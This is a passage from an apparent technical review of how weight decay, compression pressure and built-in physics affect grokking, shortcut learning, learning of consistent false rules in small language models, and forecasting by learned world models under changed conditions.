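It also shows that networks can grok without their weight norm falling. Weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor, and the rescaling undoes this, so the networks grokked at a constant norm. Varma and colleagues' efficiency account is compatible with that result, because when the norm can't grow, a network can become more confident only by using its weights more efficiently.

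Truong and colleagues argue that weight decay can't reproduce the long delays, because no strength of decay leads to such high norms. Their own data cast doubt on this. Their comparison used decay strengths of 1 and above, but in their free runs with a decay of 0.3, networks grokked at a norm of about 63, almost exactly the third value in the table. The long delays may therefore be much the same as those under weak decay.

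The law also depends on the design of the network. Many transformers include layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before this step does not change the output. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalisation, holding any one group of weights at a different norm changed the time to grok by no more than about a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the law held with an exponent of about 15, and the time to grok rose from 718 steps at 0.85 times the free-training norm to 73,966 steps at 1.15 times.

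The strength of weight decay made a large difference in Verma's transformers even though they had layer normalisation. In such networks, decay can't work simply through the total norm. Truong and colleagues cite a rival proposal by Lyle and others that the size of each update relative to the weights matters instead. Smaller weights make the same update relatively larger, so decay could speed up learning even when the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the output.

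### Grokking while the norm rises

Notsawo and colleagues showed that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights can replace weight decay. When they used an L1 penalty, which favours weights of exactly zero, to train a small network to add modulo 97, the network's L2 norm rose after memorisation without harming generalisation.

The two norms can favour different solutions. Suppose the only data are that $x + 2y = 2$, and the true answer is $x = 0$, $y = 1$. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $(0.4, 0.8)$, with a sum of 0.8 against 1 for the true answer. But the true answer has the smallest sum of absolute values, 1 against 1.2 for $(0.4, 0.8)$. Weight decay would therefore lead away from the true answer here, however long training lasted.

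Notsawo and colleagues prove a general version of the timing result. If the solutions favoured by a small penalty also generalise, the wait between memorisation and generalisation grows as $1/(\alpha\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. This holds for penalties on size, sparsity or rank. In deeper linear networks, though, gradient descent found sparse or low-rank solutions without an explicit penalty.

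Musat's theorem applies to both the L1 and L2 norms, but only to their smallest possible values. A network in training can be far from either minimum, so one norm can fall while the other rises.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report grokking with no weight decay and a steadily rising weight norm. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. However, their networks learned addition modulo 107 while also being trained to match the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. With the teacher, they grokked even with 20% of the pairs, too few for a network to grok without a teacher in 30,000 iterations.

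Without the teacher or weight decay, the network didn't grok within 15,000 iterations even with 30% of the pairs. The teacher's outputs may have supplied the guidance that weight decay normally provides. The result is a valid counterexample to the claim that the weight norm must fall, but it is weak evidence about what drives grokking without a teacher.

Truong and colleagues list two further challenges. Golechha reported grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the weight norm increased. Minegishi and others found that a sparse part of a network generalised faster than a dense network with the same norm, so the norm can't be the only factor.

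The evidence supports the claim that keeping the L2 norm high delays grokking where the norm sets the scale of the output, but these cases show that grokking doesn't require a small or falling norm. The results with other penalties suggest that sustained pressure towards a property of the rule's solution, such as sparsity, can also replace memorised answers with the rule.

### When the decay acts

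Most of these experiments keep the strength of decay constant throughout training. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, asks whether the timing of decay matters, using a task where a network must combine two operations. The task has 16 symbols and eight fixed random permutations, each of which sends every symbol to another position in the list. The input consists of a symbol and two permutations to apply in order. If the first permutation sends 3 to 7 and the second sends 7 to 12, the answer for symbol 3 is 12.

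Of the 64 ordered pairs of permutations, 45 appear in training with every symbol, and the other 19 form the off-distribution test. Each permutation appears in training, but no answer for a test pair does. The network therefore can't fill in a partly memorised table for a test pair and has to combine the two permutations.

Ali first varied the strength of constant weight decay in a two-layer transformer. One measurement, taken a fifth of the way through training, estimates how many of 64 possible directions the attention matrices use.

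| Constant decay | Directions in use | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.137 |
| 0.0003 | 38.2 | 0.681 |
| 0.001 | 32.5 | 0.925 |
| 0.003 | 25.6 | 0.281 |
| 0.01 | 21.6 | 0.105 |

More weight decay led to fewer directions, but accuracy was highest in the middle of the range. Compression helped up to a point, then probably removed directions that the network needed to combine permutations.

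Ali then applied weight decay during only part of a 20,000-step run. Its strength multiplied by its duration was the same in every schedule that used decay.

| Schedule | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| No decay | 0.151 |
| Decay throughout | 0.912 |
| First quarter | 0.151 |
| Second quarter | 0.931 |
| Last quarter | 0.735 |
| 2,000 steps, early | 0.103 |
| 2,000 steps, middle | 0.847 |
| 2,000 steps, late | 0.503 |

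Decay during a well-chosen quarter of training worked slightly better than decay throughout, but the difference means little because each average comes from three runs. In another of Ali's experiments, constant decay averaged only 0.77. Decay in the last quarter gave a measured accuracy of 0.735, although the paper's introduction describes it as no better than chance.

The useful period had a surprisingly sharp start. Delaying the first window by 100 steps raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61, and a 400-step delay raised it to 0.93. Ali concludes that decay at the very beginning has no effect because the network hasn't yet formed a memorised or a general solution, so decay can't favour one over the other.

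The timing of the decay windows doesn't fit that explanation. The window from step 0 to 5,000 shares 4,600 steps with the one from 400 to 5,400, so it contains nearly all of the decay that worked. Ali's theory predicts no effect only for a window that ends before the useful period starts, which Ali puts at roughly step 200 to 500. Strong decay in the first few hundred steps may instead do lasting harm.

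The constant schedules are consistent with this. Decay of 0.001 from the first step worked well, while 0.003 did badly. The quarter-length windows used 0.004. Applying weak decay during the first quarter alone would help to show whether early decay is harmful or merely useless.

Continuing the decay for too long can also hurt. With plain gradient descent and momentum instead of AdamW, decay in the second quarter of training gave 0.99, while constant decay gave 0.52. In a four-layer transformer, decay during windows in the middle of training gave about 0.50 on average, while constant decay gave 0.15, hardly better than no decay. Ali suggests that once a network has learned to combine permutations, further decay degrades that solution. However, the four-layer runs varied widely, with some above 0.70 and others near 0.10.

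The period when weight decay is useful also differs between kinds of task. Ali cites work by Golatkar and others, who found that weight decay in image classifiers mattered most early in training and had little effect near the end.

### The size of the starting weights

The random weights at the start of training can also influence the norm. Ali cites Zhang and others, who recommend small starting weights so that networks combine operations instead of memorising. To test this, Ali multiplied the usual starting scale by a factor $\gamma$ and trained 12 networks for each value of $\gamma$, with decay in a window chosen to suit that value.

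At $\gamma = 0.5$, eight of the 12 networks got more than half of the new pairs right, and at 0.7 and 1.1 all 12 did. Average accuracy was 0.64 at 0.5, 0.85 at 0.7 and 0.97 at 1.1. Some networks with small starting weights still reached at least 0.99, so they could learn the general solution, but training reached it less reliably.

Ali's simplified model suggests a reason. Combining two permutations takes two matrices that work together, and the training signal for each is multiplied by the size of the other. The general solution therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\gamma^2$, while the memorised solution's growth rate doesn't depend on $\gamma$. Halving the starting weights makes the general solution grow four times more slowly, so memorisation stays ahead for longer.

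In Truong and colleagues' experiment on modular addition, the size of the starting weights mattered little. When they shrank those weights and then trained the networks freely, the norm returned to its usual course and the networks grokked at the usual time. Starting with a small norm is therefore a poor substitute for a penalty that continues to act during training.

### Tasks without a useful window

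Ali found no advantage to timed decay in addition modulo 67. With constant decay, a network grokked at about step 700. With decay only between 10% and 60% of the way through training, it took about 3,500 steps. Both runs ended with nearly perfect accuracy. Ali takes this as a sign that grokking needs a continuous pull towards a suitable norm.

The comparison can't rule out a useful window, though, because the timed schedule applied no decay during the first tenth of training. If training lasted 20,000 steps, as in the other timed experiments, decay began at step 2,000, long after the network with constant decay had grokked. The experiment shows that starting decay late delays grokking in this task, but a shorter period of decay at the beginning might have been enough.

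Timing made no difference on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. In the version Ali used, the training data contain the command "jump" only on its own, and the test uses combinations such as "jump twice". The network got no test sequence completely right under any schedule. The share of correct individual symbols was 0.49 without decay and between 0.55 and 0.57 with it, whether decay came early, in the middle or throughout. Training never reached a general solution, so changing when decay acted could not select one.

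## When the shortest description is a shortcut or a consistent error

Even if training always found the shortest description of its data, that description might not be the rule that produced them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on one hospital's scans. It combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions, and had learned little about pneumonia itself.

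A shortcut like this works on new data from the same distribution and fails under other conditions. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. The network classified by position, so it did no better than guessing once the positions changed. Classifying by shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

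Researchers often attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested this with images that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between images reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made no difference. In artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the answer better.

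### When a longer rule becomes worthwhile

Marty and colleagues explain such choices with the MDL total. Suppose a model takes $L$ bits to describe and needs $e$ more bits per label than the best possible predictor. For $N$ examples, its total is $L + Ne$, leaving out the bits that every model needs. Setting two totals equal gives the switching point, the number of examples at which a longer, more accurate model B overtakes a shorter, less accurate model A:

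$$N = \frac{L_B - L_A}{e_A - e_B}.$$

This is the same calculation that decides when a law beats a surface regularity, but a third model can make the law lose again.

Suppose we have three models, with numbers invented for illustration. A shortcut takes 500 bits to describe and needs 0.30 excess bits per label. A robust rule that also works under new conditions takes 5,000 bits to describe and needs 0.05 excess bits per label. An environment-specific model takes 50,000 bits and needs no excess bits. It identifies the setting each example came from and uses whatever pattern holds there, much as the pneumonia network did with hospitals.

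| Examples | Shortcut (bits) | Robust rule (bits) | Environment-specific model (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **3,500** | 5,500 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,500 | **10,000** | 50,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 600,500 | 105,000 | **50,000** |

An ideal compressor would switch from the shortcut to the robust rule at 4,500/0.25 = 18,000 examples, and from the robust rule to the environment-specific model at 45,000/0.05 = 900,000.

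The switch to the robust rule never happens if the shortcut predicts the training labels equally well, as position did for the stars and moons. Geirhos and colleagues warn that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcuts, so collecting more of the same data is often not enough.

### More pressure acts like less data

A training objective can also give the model's bits extra weight. With weight $\lambda$, the total becomes $\lambda L + Ne$ and the switching point becomes

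$$N = \lambda\,\frac{L_B - L_A}{e_A - e_B}.$$

Doubling the weight doubles both limits in the example, to 36,000 and 1,800,000. The best choice then changes from the robust rule to the shortcut with 25,000 examples, and from the environment-specific model to the robust rule with a million. More compression pressure therefore helps against the environment-specific model but worsens the shortcut problem. This follows from the formula, and Marty and colleagues didn't test it by varying the weight.

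Dividing the total by $\lambda$ gives $L + (N/\lambda)e$, so doubling the weight has the same effect on the choice as halving the dataset. Anyone setting the weight would need to know whether the model is closer to using a shortcut or to memorising its environments, and they couldn't learn this from ordinary test data from the same environments.

For some problems, the robust rule is never the best choice, whatever the weight or the amount of data. If the rule took 42,000 bits, it would overtake the shortcut only at 166,000 examples, but the environment-specific model would already have overtaken it at 160,000.

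### Measuring complexity by the speed of learning

To apply the formula to real networks, Marty and colleagues got a value for $L$ from the prequential code, in which the sender and receiver train identical networks on the answers sent so far. Blier and Ollivier (2018) had found in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this code compresses well with deep networks. It reduced the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length.

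As before, the model's description length is the total excess over the level the network finally reaches:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}}\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of bits for the $i$-th answer. For example, suppose the first 100 answers take 1 bit each, the next 100 take 0.4, the next 200 take 0.1, and all later ones take 0.05. The excess is 95 + 35 + 10 = 140 bits. A network that learned the same thing twice as fast would have half the description length, so a simple model, by this measure, is one that a network learns from few examples.

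The result depends on the learner as well as on the rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* describes the prequential code length as the information content of a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. The bound that Yang and colleagues prove also depends on the learner, because its code gives short descriptions to the networks that the training procedure often produces. The estimate can also be impossible as a length, as it was for three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100, which had negative values. These were small networks with very strong weight decay that hadn't fitted their training data. Finzi and colleagues regard prequential coding as a crude but convenient starting point.

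### The coloured digits

In Marty and colleagues' experiments, a network had to classify handwritten digits by whether they were at least 5. The images came from two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

In one experiment, three-quarters of the images came from the first environment. A network that used only colour would be right 75% of the time and need 0.81 bits to encode each label, while one that read the digit perfectly would need none. Colour is much easier to learn, so the formula predicts that networks will use colour when data are scarce and switch to the digit as the amount of data grows.

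In the other experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so even a network that read every digit perfectly would need 0.61 bits per label. They coloured each image according to its label after the flipping and put a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels, along one edge. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks. A network that memorised all 100 could identify the environment, combine it with the colour and get every label right, including the flipped ones. The formula predicts that the network will switch from using the digit to using the watermark.

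Marty and colleagues measured a feature's complexity by shuffling all the others, so that a network could learn only that one, and training new networks on increasingly large samples. They then trained networks on the original data and shuffled one feature at a time, using the drop in accuracy to test which features the networks used.

Both switches occurred at about the predicted dataset sizes. In the second experiment, the networks relied on the digit most at intermediate sizes and switched to the watermark at larger ones, so more data from the same two environments made them less robust. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can act as regularisation, which matches the formula, where less data is equivalent to more pressure.

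In repeated comparisons with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is good evidence that the formula captures how a feature's accuracy and difficulty together determine when these networks use it.

This result is weaker evidence that pressure towards short descriptions explains which features the networks used. The prediction was based on how many examples similar networks needed to learn each feature alone, and it was compared with how many they needed to start using that feature when others were available. A network that simply learns easy features first might behave in much the same way. The same difficulty applies to Song and Ye's small transformers, which generalised because the rule was quicker to learn than the table.

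Marty and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Each of their candidate models uses a separate feature, and some features predict perfectly, whereas real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact. The ideal compressor in their theory drops the old feature at once, but the networks switched gradually and probably used both for a while. The networks trained on coloured digits were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because every point on a prequential curve requires training a network from scratch.

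They suggest that pretraining could help by giving a network part of the robust rule in advance. If this shortened the robust rule in the invented example from 5,000 bits to 1,000, the rule would overtake the shortcut at 2,000 examples instead of 18,000. They didn't test whether pretraining helps, and it could equally make the shortcut or the environments easier to learn.

### Weight penalties and backgrounds

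Weight decay is the most common form of compression pressure, and it can increase a model's reliance on a shortcut. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear models with an L2 penalty. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, and a spurious part, such as the blue water behind it. The label depends only on the core part, but the two parts are correlated. To measure how much a model uses the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated object and check how strongly the output still follows the original label.

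A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the object and the background are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the label equals the object's number, and data are unlimited. Minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\tau$ times the sum of squared weights gives these weights:

| Penalty $\tau$ | Weight on object | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
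| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the model ignores the background. A penalty on squared weights favours spreading the weight over correlated inputs, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than a single weight of 1. The background's weight peaks at $\tau = 0.6$ and then falls, but only because all the outputs are shrinking. It keeps growing relative to the object's weight.

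Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the inputs, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance on the background is still rising. Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data therefore produces a model that uses the background, which helps as long as boats in the test data also tend to be on blue water.

They also trained a two-layer neural network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it relied on the colour or background even with almost no penalty. Their analysis of a related model, a very wide network in which only the last layer is trained, suggests why. Even with zero penalty, this model makes the same predictions as a linear model with a positive penalty.

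These results don't show that a shorter description would use the background. In the small example, the model with weights of 1 and 0 is also the easiest to write down, and the L2 penalty leads training away from it. This is another case where the weight norm is a poor proxy for description length.

Other penalties can have the opposite effect. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalises the size of a network's internal representation instead of its weights. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy for the minority groups rose steadily as the penalty increased, and eventually passed the average. Only a penalty large enough to overwhelm the classification loss did harm. In tests on two image datasets, the method did significantly better than weight decay on the group with the lowest accuracy, with little loss of average accuracy.

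The choice of optimiser also matters, because a bias towards simple features helps only if the right feature is the simple one. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which tends to learn the dominant feature first, with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns features more evenly. The researchers added a pixel to images of handwritten digits, and in training this pixel predicted the label. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on it and Muon did better.

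### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

A false rule can also be as short as the true one. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

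The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might give 2x + 11, while a consistent error might multiply only the first term in the brackets, which gives 2x + 5. Each random error has to be encoded separately, but the false rule takes about as many bits as the true one and covers every problem of its type. Compression therefore gives no reason to favour the true rule over a consistent false one that is equally common.

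Krestnikov's main measure is the probability a model assigns to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it assigns to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%, which means it has no preference between correct and wrong solutions.

In models with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors. Across model sizes, its share was 43.5–48.8% against the main consistent false rules. Part of the shortfall from 50% arises because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was 46.7–49.3%.

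In a second training set, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the 86-million-weight models gave the right solution 59.4% of the time when the errors were random and 50.1% when they were consistent. This agrees with the first training set, so the result at that size is fairly solid. The evidence for smaller models is mixed. In the first training set, with random errors, models gave the right solution only 18.6% of the time at 3.5 million weights, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. These low figures don't show that small models favour the errors in their training data, because small models also make mistakes of their own. In a related test with no wrong solutions in the training data, a model with 3.5 million weights scored only 64.1%, while one with 86 million scored 99.7%.

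Perfect compression would produce a share of exactly 50%, not 59%, because half of the training solutions are correct. This holds whether the errors are random or consistent. A share of 59% raises the loss about 0.024 bits per solution above the minimum. The preference for correct answers must therefore come from something the network has not fully learned about the random errors, such as which wrong answers can occur.

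Consistent errors were just as hard to filter out of ordinary text. Krestnikov replaced names throughout half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models gave the original version the higher probability in only 45.9–48.7% of cases. When a false mathematical rule was more common than the true one, small models followed it, giving the false solution the higher probability in 72% of cases when 60% of solutions were wrong and in 90% of cases when 80% were wrong.

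### Two experiments that became negative controls

The first version of Krestnikov's paper also claimed that a model's preference for the truth grows with the number of bits needed to describe the errors. Two experiments seemed to support this, but the latest version uses them as negative controls, which check whether a measurement changes even when the effect it should detect does not.

One experiment used several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Recording the choices takes one bit per problem with two rules and 3.3 bits with ten, so more rules make the errors harder to compress. The original measure compared the correct solution with a single wrong one and counted how often the correct one had the higher probability. These are the results for models with 3.5 million weights:

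| False rules | Correct solution wins the comparison | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

The comparison improved sharply, but the correct solution's share didn't rise. With more rules, the model divides the probability of being wrong among more answers. If it gives 40% to the correct answer and 6% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer wins every comparison, even though the wrong answers together have 60% of the probability.

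The other experiment used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants, so longer tables took more bits to describe. In the models with 86 million weights, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew, when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer the rule gave. When he compared it with all the wrong answers in the family, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The models increasingly failed to learn the longer tables, so they spread their probability over many wrong answers instead of concentrating it on one.

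A direct check on compressibility had the same flaw. Across nine training conditions, the comparison score had a correlation of 0.67 with the difference in how well a file compressor shrank correct and wrong solutions. But adding false rules raises both the score and the difference, and among the conditions with different numbers of rules, the correlation disappears when the share replaces the comparison score.

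The latest version withdraws the claims that preference grows with description length, that models favour consistent errors over the truth, and that the preference for truth over random errors appears at every model size. The apparent preference for consistent errors came from the difference in solution length. One exception to the main pattern remains unexplained. The false rule with a single constant is perfectly consistent, but the correct solution's share stayed above 50% against it at every model size.

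### Errors that a model can predict

A later experiment suggests that the models' ability to predict the errors matters more than the length of the rule behind them. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus a number from a ten-entry table. In one version, the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied determined the entry, so a model could learn the choice. In two harder versions, the choice depended on the sum of two or three last digits. For comparison, another training set drew errors at random from a larger family.

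In models with 474 million weights, the correct answer's share was 54.9% with random errors, 49% with the two harder rules and 43.4% with the easy one. The contrast between random errors and the easy rule persisted up to 3.08 billion weights, where the shares were 56.6% and 43.7%.

The 43.4% may mean that training on predictable errors made the models less confident in the correct answer, rather than that they came to favour the false rule. The correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selected. The saved results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The training sets also contained different problems.

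Predictable errors also take fewer bits to store, because the model doesn't need to record a separate choice for each problem. The result is therefore compatible with a preference for whatever compresses best, but Krestnikov didn't measure how many bits the models used and treats compression only as an interpretation.

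## Learned physics under changed conditions

Compression can lead a network to learn a shortcut or a consistent error if it describes the training data as briefly as the underlying law does. Researchers who know some of the physics can instead supply it by training the network to predict a physical quantity, or by building part of an equation into how the network computes the next state. If the network then follows the law, it should forecast better when masses, orbits or the length of the forecast change.

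### Adding physics to an orbit forecaster

Christou and colleagues started with a long-context orbit forecaster much like Vafa and colleagues'. They kept next-token prediction and added physics in several ways. They trained one version to also predict the planet's angular momentum, which depends on the planet's mass, distance from the star and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. The network doesn't use this extra output when it forecasts.

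The relative version predicts how the planet moves with respect to its star. The pairwise version adds a small network that computes a candidate for the planet's next step from its distance to the other bodies and their relative motion, so that rotating the system rotates the candidate step too. A temporal-consistency loss trains the network so that a planet's displacement predicts how its activations change between frames.

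Each model received 32 frames from each of 16 new systems and generated the next 128. The last two columns come from separate tests, one with 64 frames of very elongated orbits (eccentricity 0.75) and one with 400 frames. The numbers are mean squared position errors in square astronomical units, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | 128 frames | Elongated orbits | 400 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
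| Plain | 1.08 | – | – |
| Plain + angular momentum | 0.14 | – | – |
| Relative | 0.20 | 1.63 | 16.6 |
| Relative + temporal consistency | 0.14 | 0.76 | 5.0 |
| Pairwise | 0.06 | 1.05 | 6.4 |
| Pairwise + temporal consistency | 0.14 | 1.34 | 15.4 |

Angular momentum helps less than the average errors suggest. When Christou and colleagues extended the comparison to five pairs of runs, angular momentum helped in all five, but one very bad plain run accounts for most of the difference in average error. The median error was 0.18 without angular momentum and 0.13 with it. As a control, they replaced angular momentum with a similar quantity that isn't conserved, and angular momentum did better in only three of five pairs.

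Computing angular momentum also requires velocities and masses, which the plain model never received. When both models received these as inputs, angular momentum still lowered the average error from 0.23 to 0.14, but it helped in only three of five pairs. It also made the predicted angular momentum drift more, and it gave the lower average error in only three of 12 test conditions. The velocities and masses may therefore explain part of the original gain.

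The elongated orbits were within the training distribution, since about 1% of the training orbits were at least that elongated. In a broader test with stars heavier than any in training, all four relative and pairwise models had average errors above 100.

Adding an extra planet caused even larger errors. Planets don't pull on one another in these simulations, so the original planet's orbit stays the same. But the pairwise model was trained only on systems with one planet, and its error for the original planet rose from 0.62 to 12,795. For comparison, assuming that the planet never moves gives an error of 5.1. Running the model separately on each star-planet pair fixes the problem, but this requires the experimenter to know that the planets don't interact.

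### Force readouts and forecasts

Training the plain model to predict the force didn't improve its forecasts. Its average error was 4.88 with force training and 1.08 without it, but the three runs varied too much to conclude that force training makes the forecasts worse.

Better forecasting also didn't make the physics easier to extract from the networks. The pairwise model's forecasting error was about two-thirds lower than the relative model's, yet linear probes for acceleration did hardly better than guessing zero on both. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit, a test similar to the inductive bias probe. They scored the predicted force directions by their cosine with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The pairwise model forecast best but averaged 0.25, below the plain model's 0.34. The relative model with temporal consistency reached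 0.54, and without further training it scored 0.41 when the star's mass was doubled. These scores come from a single pretraining run per model.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) reports the same split in a simulated environment with hidden physical parameters. Some models' forecasts depended correctly on a parameter that a linear probe could barely recover, while other models' forecasts depended incorrectly on a parameter that the probe could recover well.

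### Rolling forward with learned mechanics

Christou and colleagues also built physics into the step that produces the forecast. Their visual models receive two images of a pendulum and forecast the next 400 steps, or 20 seconds. The baseline repeatedly predicts the features of the next image and decodes them into an angle and a velocity. The physics version decodes the angle $q$ and velocity $v$ once, then calculates the motion from

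$$\dot q = v, \qquad \dot v = -V'(q) - d(q)\,v.$$

Here $V$ is a learned potential energy and $d$ is a learned damping coefficient, which is zero for an undamped pendulum. The typical error fell from 0.8814 to 0.2212 radians for a simple pendulum and from 1.1261 to 0.0446 for a damped one. Forecasts also improved for a spring and a double pendulum, in one run each.

The two versions' image networks made identical predictions, so the improvement came entirely from the different way of calculating motion. To find out how much the energy equation contributed, Christou and colleagues replaced it with a network that could output any acceleration, keeping the training labels, starting states and numerical solver the same. For the simple pendulum, the error was 0.215 with the energy equation and 0.248 without it. For the damped pendulum, the two errors were almost equal. Most of the gain over the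 baseline therefore came from tracking position and velocity, training on true accelerations and using a good solver. The energy equation had a clearer benefit for the simple pendulum's energy, which drifted about 39 times less.

The table shows the errors, in radians, when the test conditions changed without any retraining.

| Condition | Simple: baseline | Simple: mechanics | Damped: baseline | Damped: mechanics |
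|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.88 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.04 |
| Half gravity | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 times gravity | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 times the length, same image | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Different bob colour | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.13 | 0.17 |

The gain disappears for the simple pendulum. A one-metre pendulum makes about ten small swings in 20 seconds, but about 12 if gravity is 1.5 times as strong. Two images don't show the change in gravity, so the model calculates the right kind of motion at the wrong speed, and its predicted swings soon fall out of phase with the actual ones.

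Under changed gravity or length, the learned mechanics predicted the damped pendulum's motion no better than assuming that it hangs still throughout. By a small-angle estimate, that assumption would give an error of roughly 0.3 radians. The errors seem smaller for the damped pendulum, but its swing also shrinks to about 5% of its starting size during the forecast.

A learned equation does make such changes easier to correct for, because only one number has to change. Christou and colleagues estimated the ratio of gravity to length from 32 frames, without changing the network's weights. With exact angles and velocities, the forecasting error fell from 0.72 to 0.001. With values decoded from images, it fell only from 0.75 to 0.62. The equation transferred well, but the decoded values weren't accurate enough for it to forecast well. In another experiment, better velocity estimates nearly halved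 the error in the ratio but made the forecasts worse.

Measurement matters just as much in real video. In *LaWM*, Xiao and Ghaffari (2026) trained a model with learned mechanics on clips of 12 kinds of motion. Its error was 0.368, against 0.615 for the best rival system. But when rival networks without built-in mechanics received the same object positions, their errors were 0.355 to 0.362, so better tracking explains the gain. Mechanics helped more on kinds of motion absent from training. Given the same positions, models with built-in mechanics had errors of 0.375 to 0.436 on these motions, and the others had errors of 0.439 to 0.488.

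### Compressing a clip to find what changed

A network can also infer a changed constant from a short recording. *PhysiCalWorld* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compresses a clip of a robot interacting with a scene into one token and gives that token to a world model. Training pairs each clip with another from a scene with the same physics, without specifying what the scenes share. The token is useful if it captures those shared properties.

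For a two-jointed arm with unfamiliar damping, the predicted and true positions overlapped by 51% when the model received the token, 39% when it received the raw clip and 33% without a clip. With the true damping values, the overlap was 59%. Outside the training range, though, the model with the true values deteriorated sharply, while the one with the token held up. This result favours a learned bottleneck, but it comes from varying the damping of only one joint. The version with the token also has an extra network for reading the clip, so the comparison with the raw clip doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

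### Building in how a parameter acts

A network that receives a parameter as an ordinary input has no training data on what happens outside the parameter's usual range. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure*, address this by specifying how the parameter enters the equations:

$$G(z;\theta) = \theta\, g(z) + h(z).$$

The network learns $g$ and $h$ for a system with state $z$ and parameter $\theta$. If $g$ and $h$ are accurate for the states the system visits, the predictions for a new $\theta$ are accurate too. Without such a rule, training data with only positive charges can't determine whether the force depends on the charge $q$ or on its absolute value $|q|$.

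The experimenters tested small models, with about 9,000 weights, on three simulations: charged particles in a ring-shaped cavity, charged particles on a grid, and shallow water. They supplied the general form of the equations, a type of energy function that keeps the system's state from growing without limit, and a damping term that can only remove energy. They also specified where damping and outside forces act. Training determined the specific energy function, the strength of the damping and the remaining physical relationships.

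One control replaced the parameter rule with an unrestricted network, and another had no built-in structure. An error of 1 in the table is as large as the natural variation in the motion.

| Test | Full structure | No parameter rule | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge reversed in the cavity: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Charge reversed on the grid: successful runs | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
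| Gravity raised from 1.0 to 1.5 in water: error | $6.8 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1.06 | 2,500 |
| 100 times the training length in the cavity: runs that stayed bounded | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The controls in the cavity usually failed by keeping the particles circling in the same direction after the charge changed sign. They had learned a surface regularity of the training data, in which all the particles circled that way.

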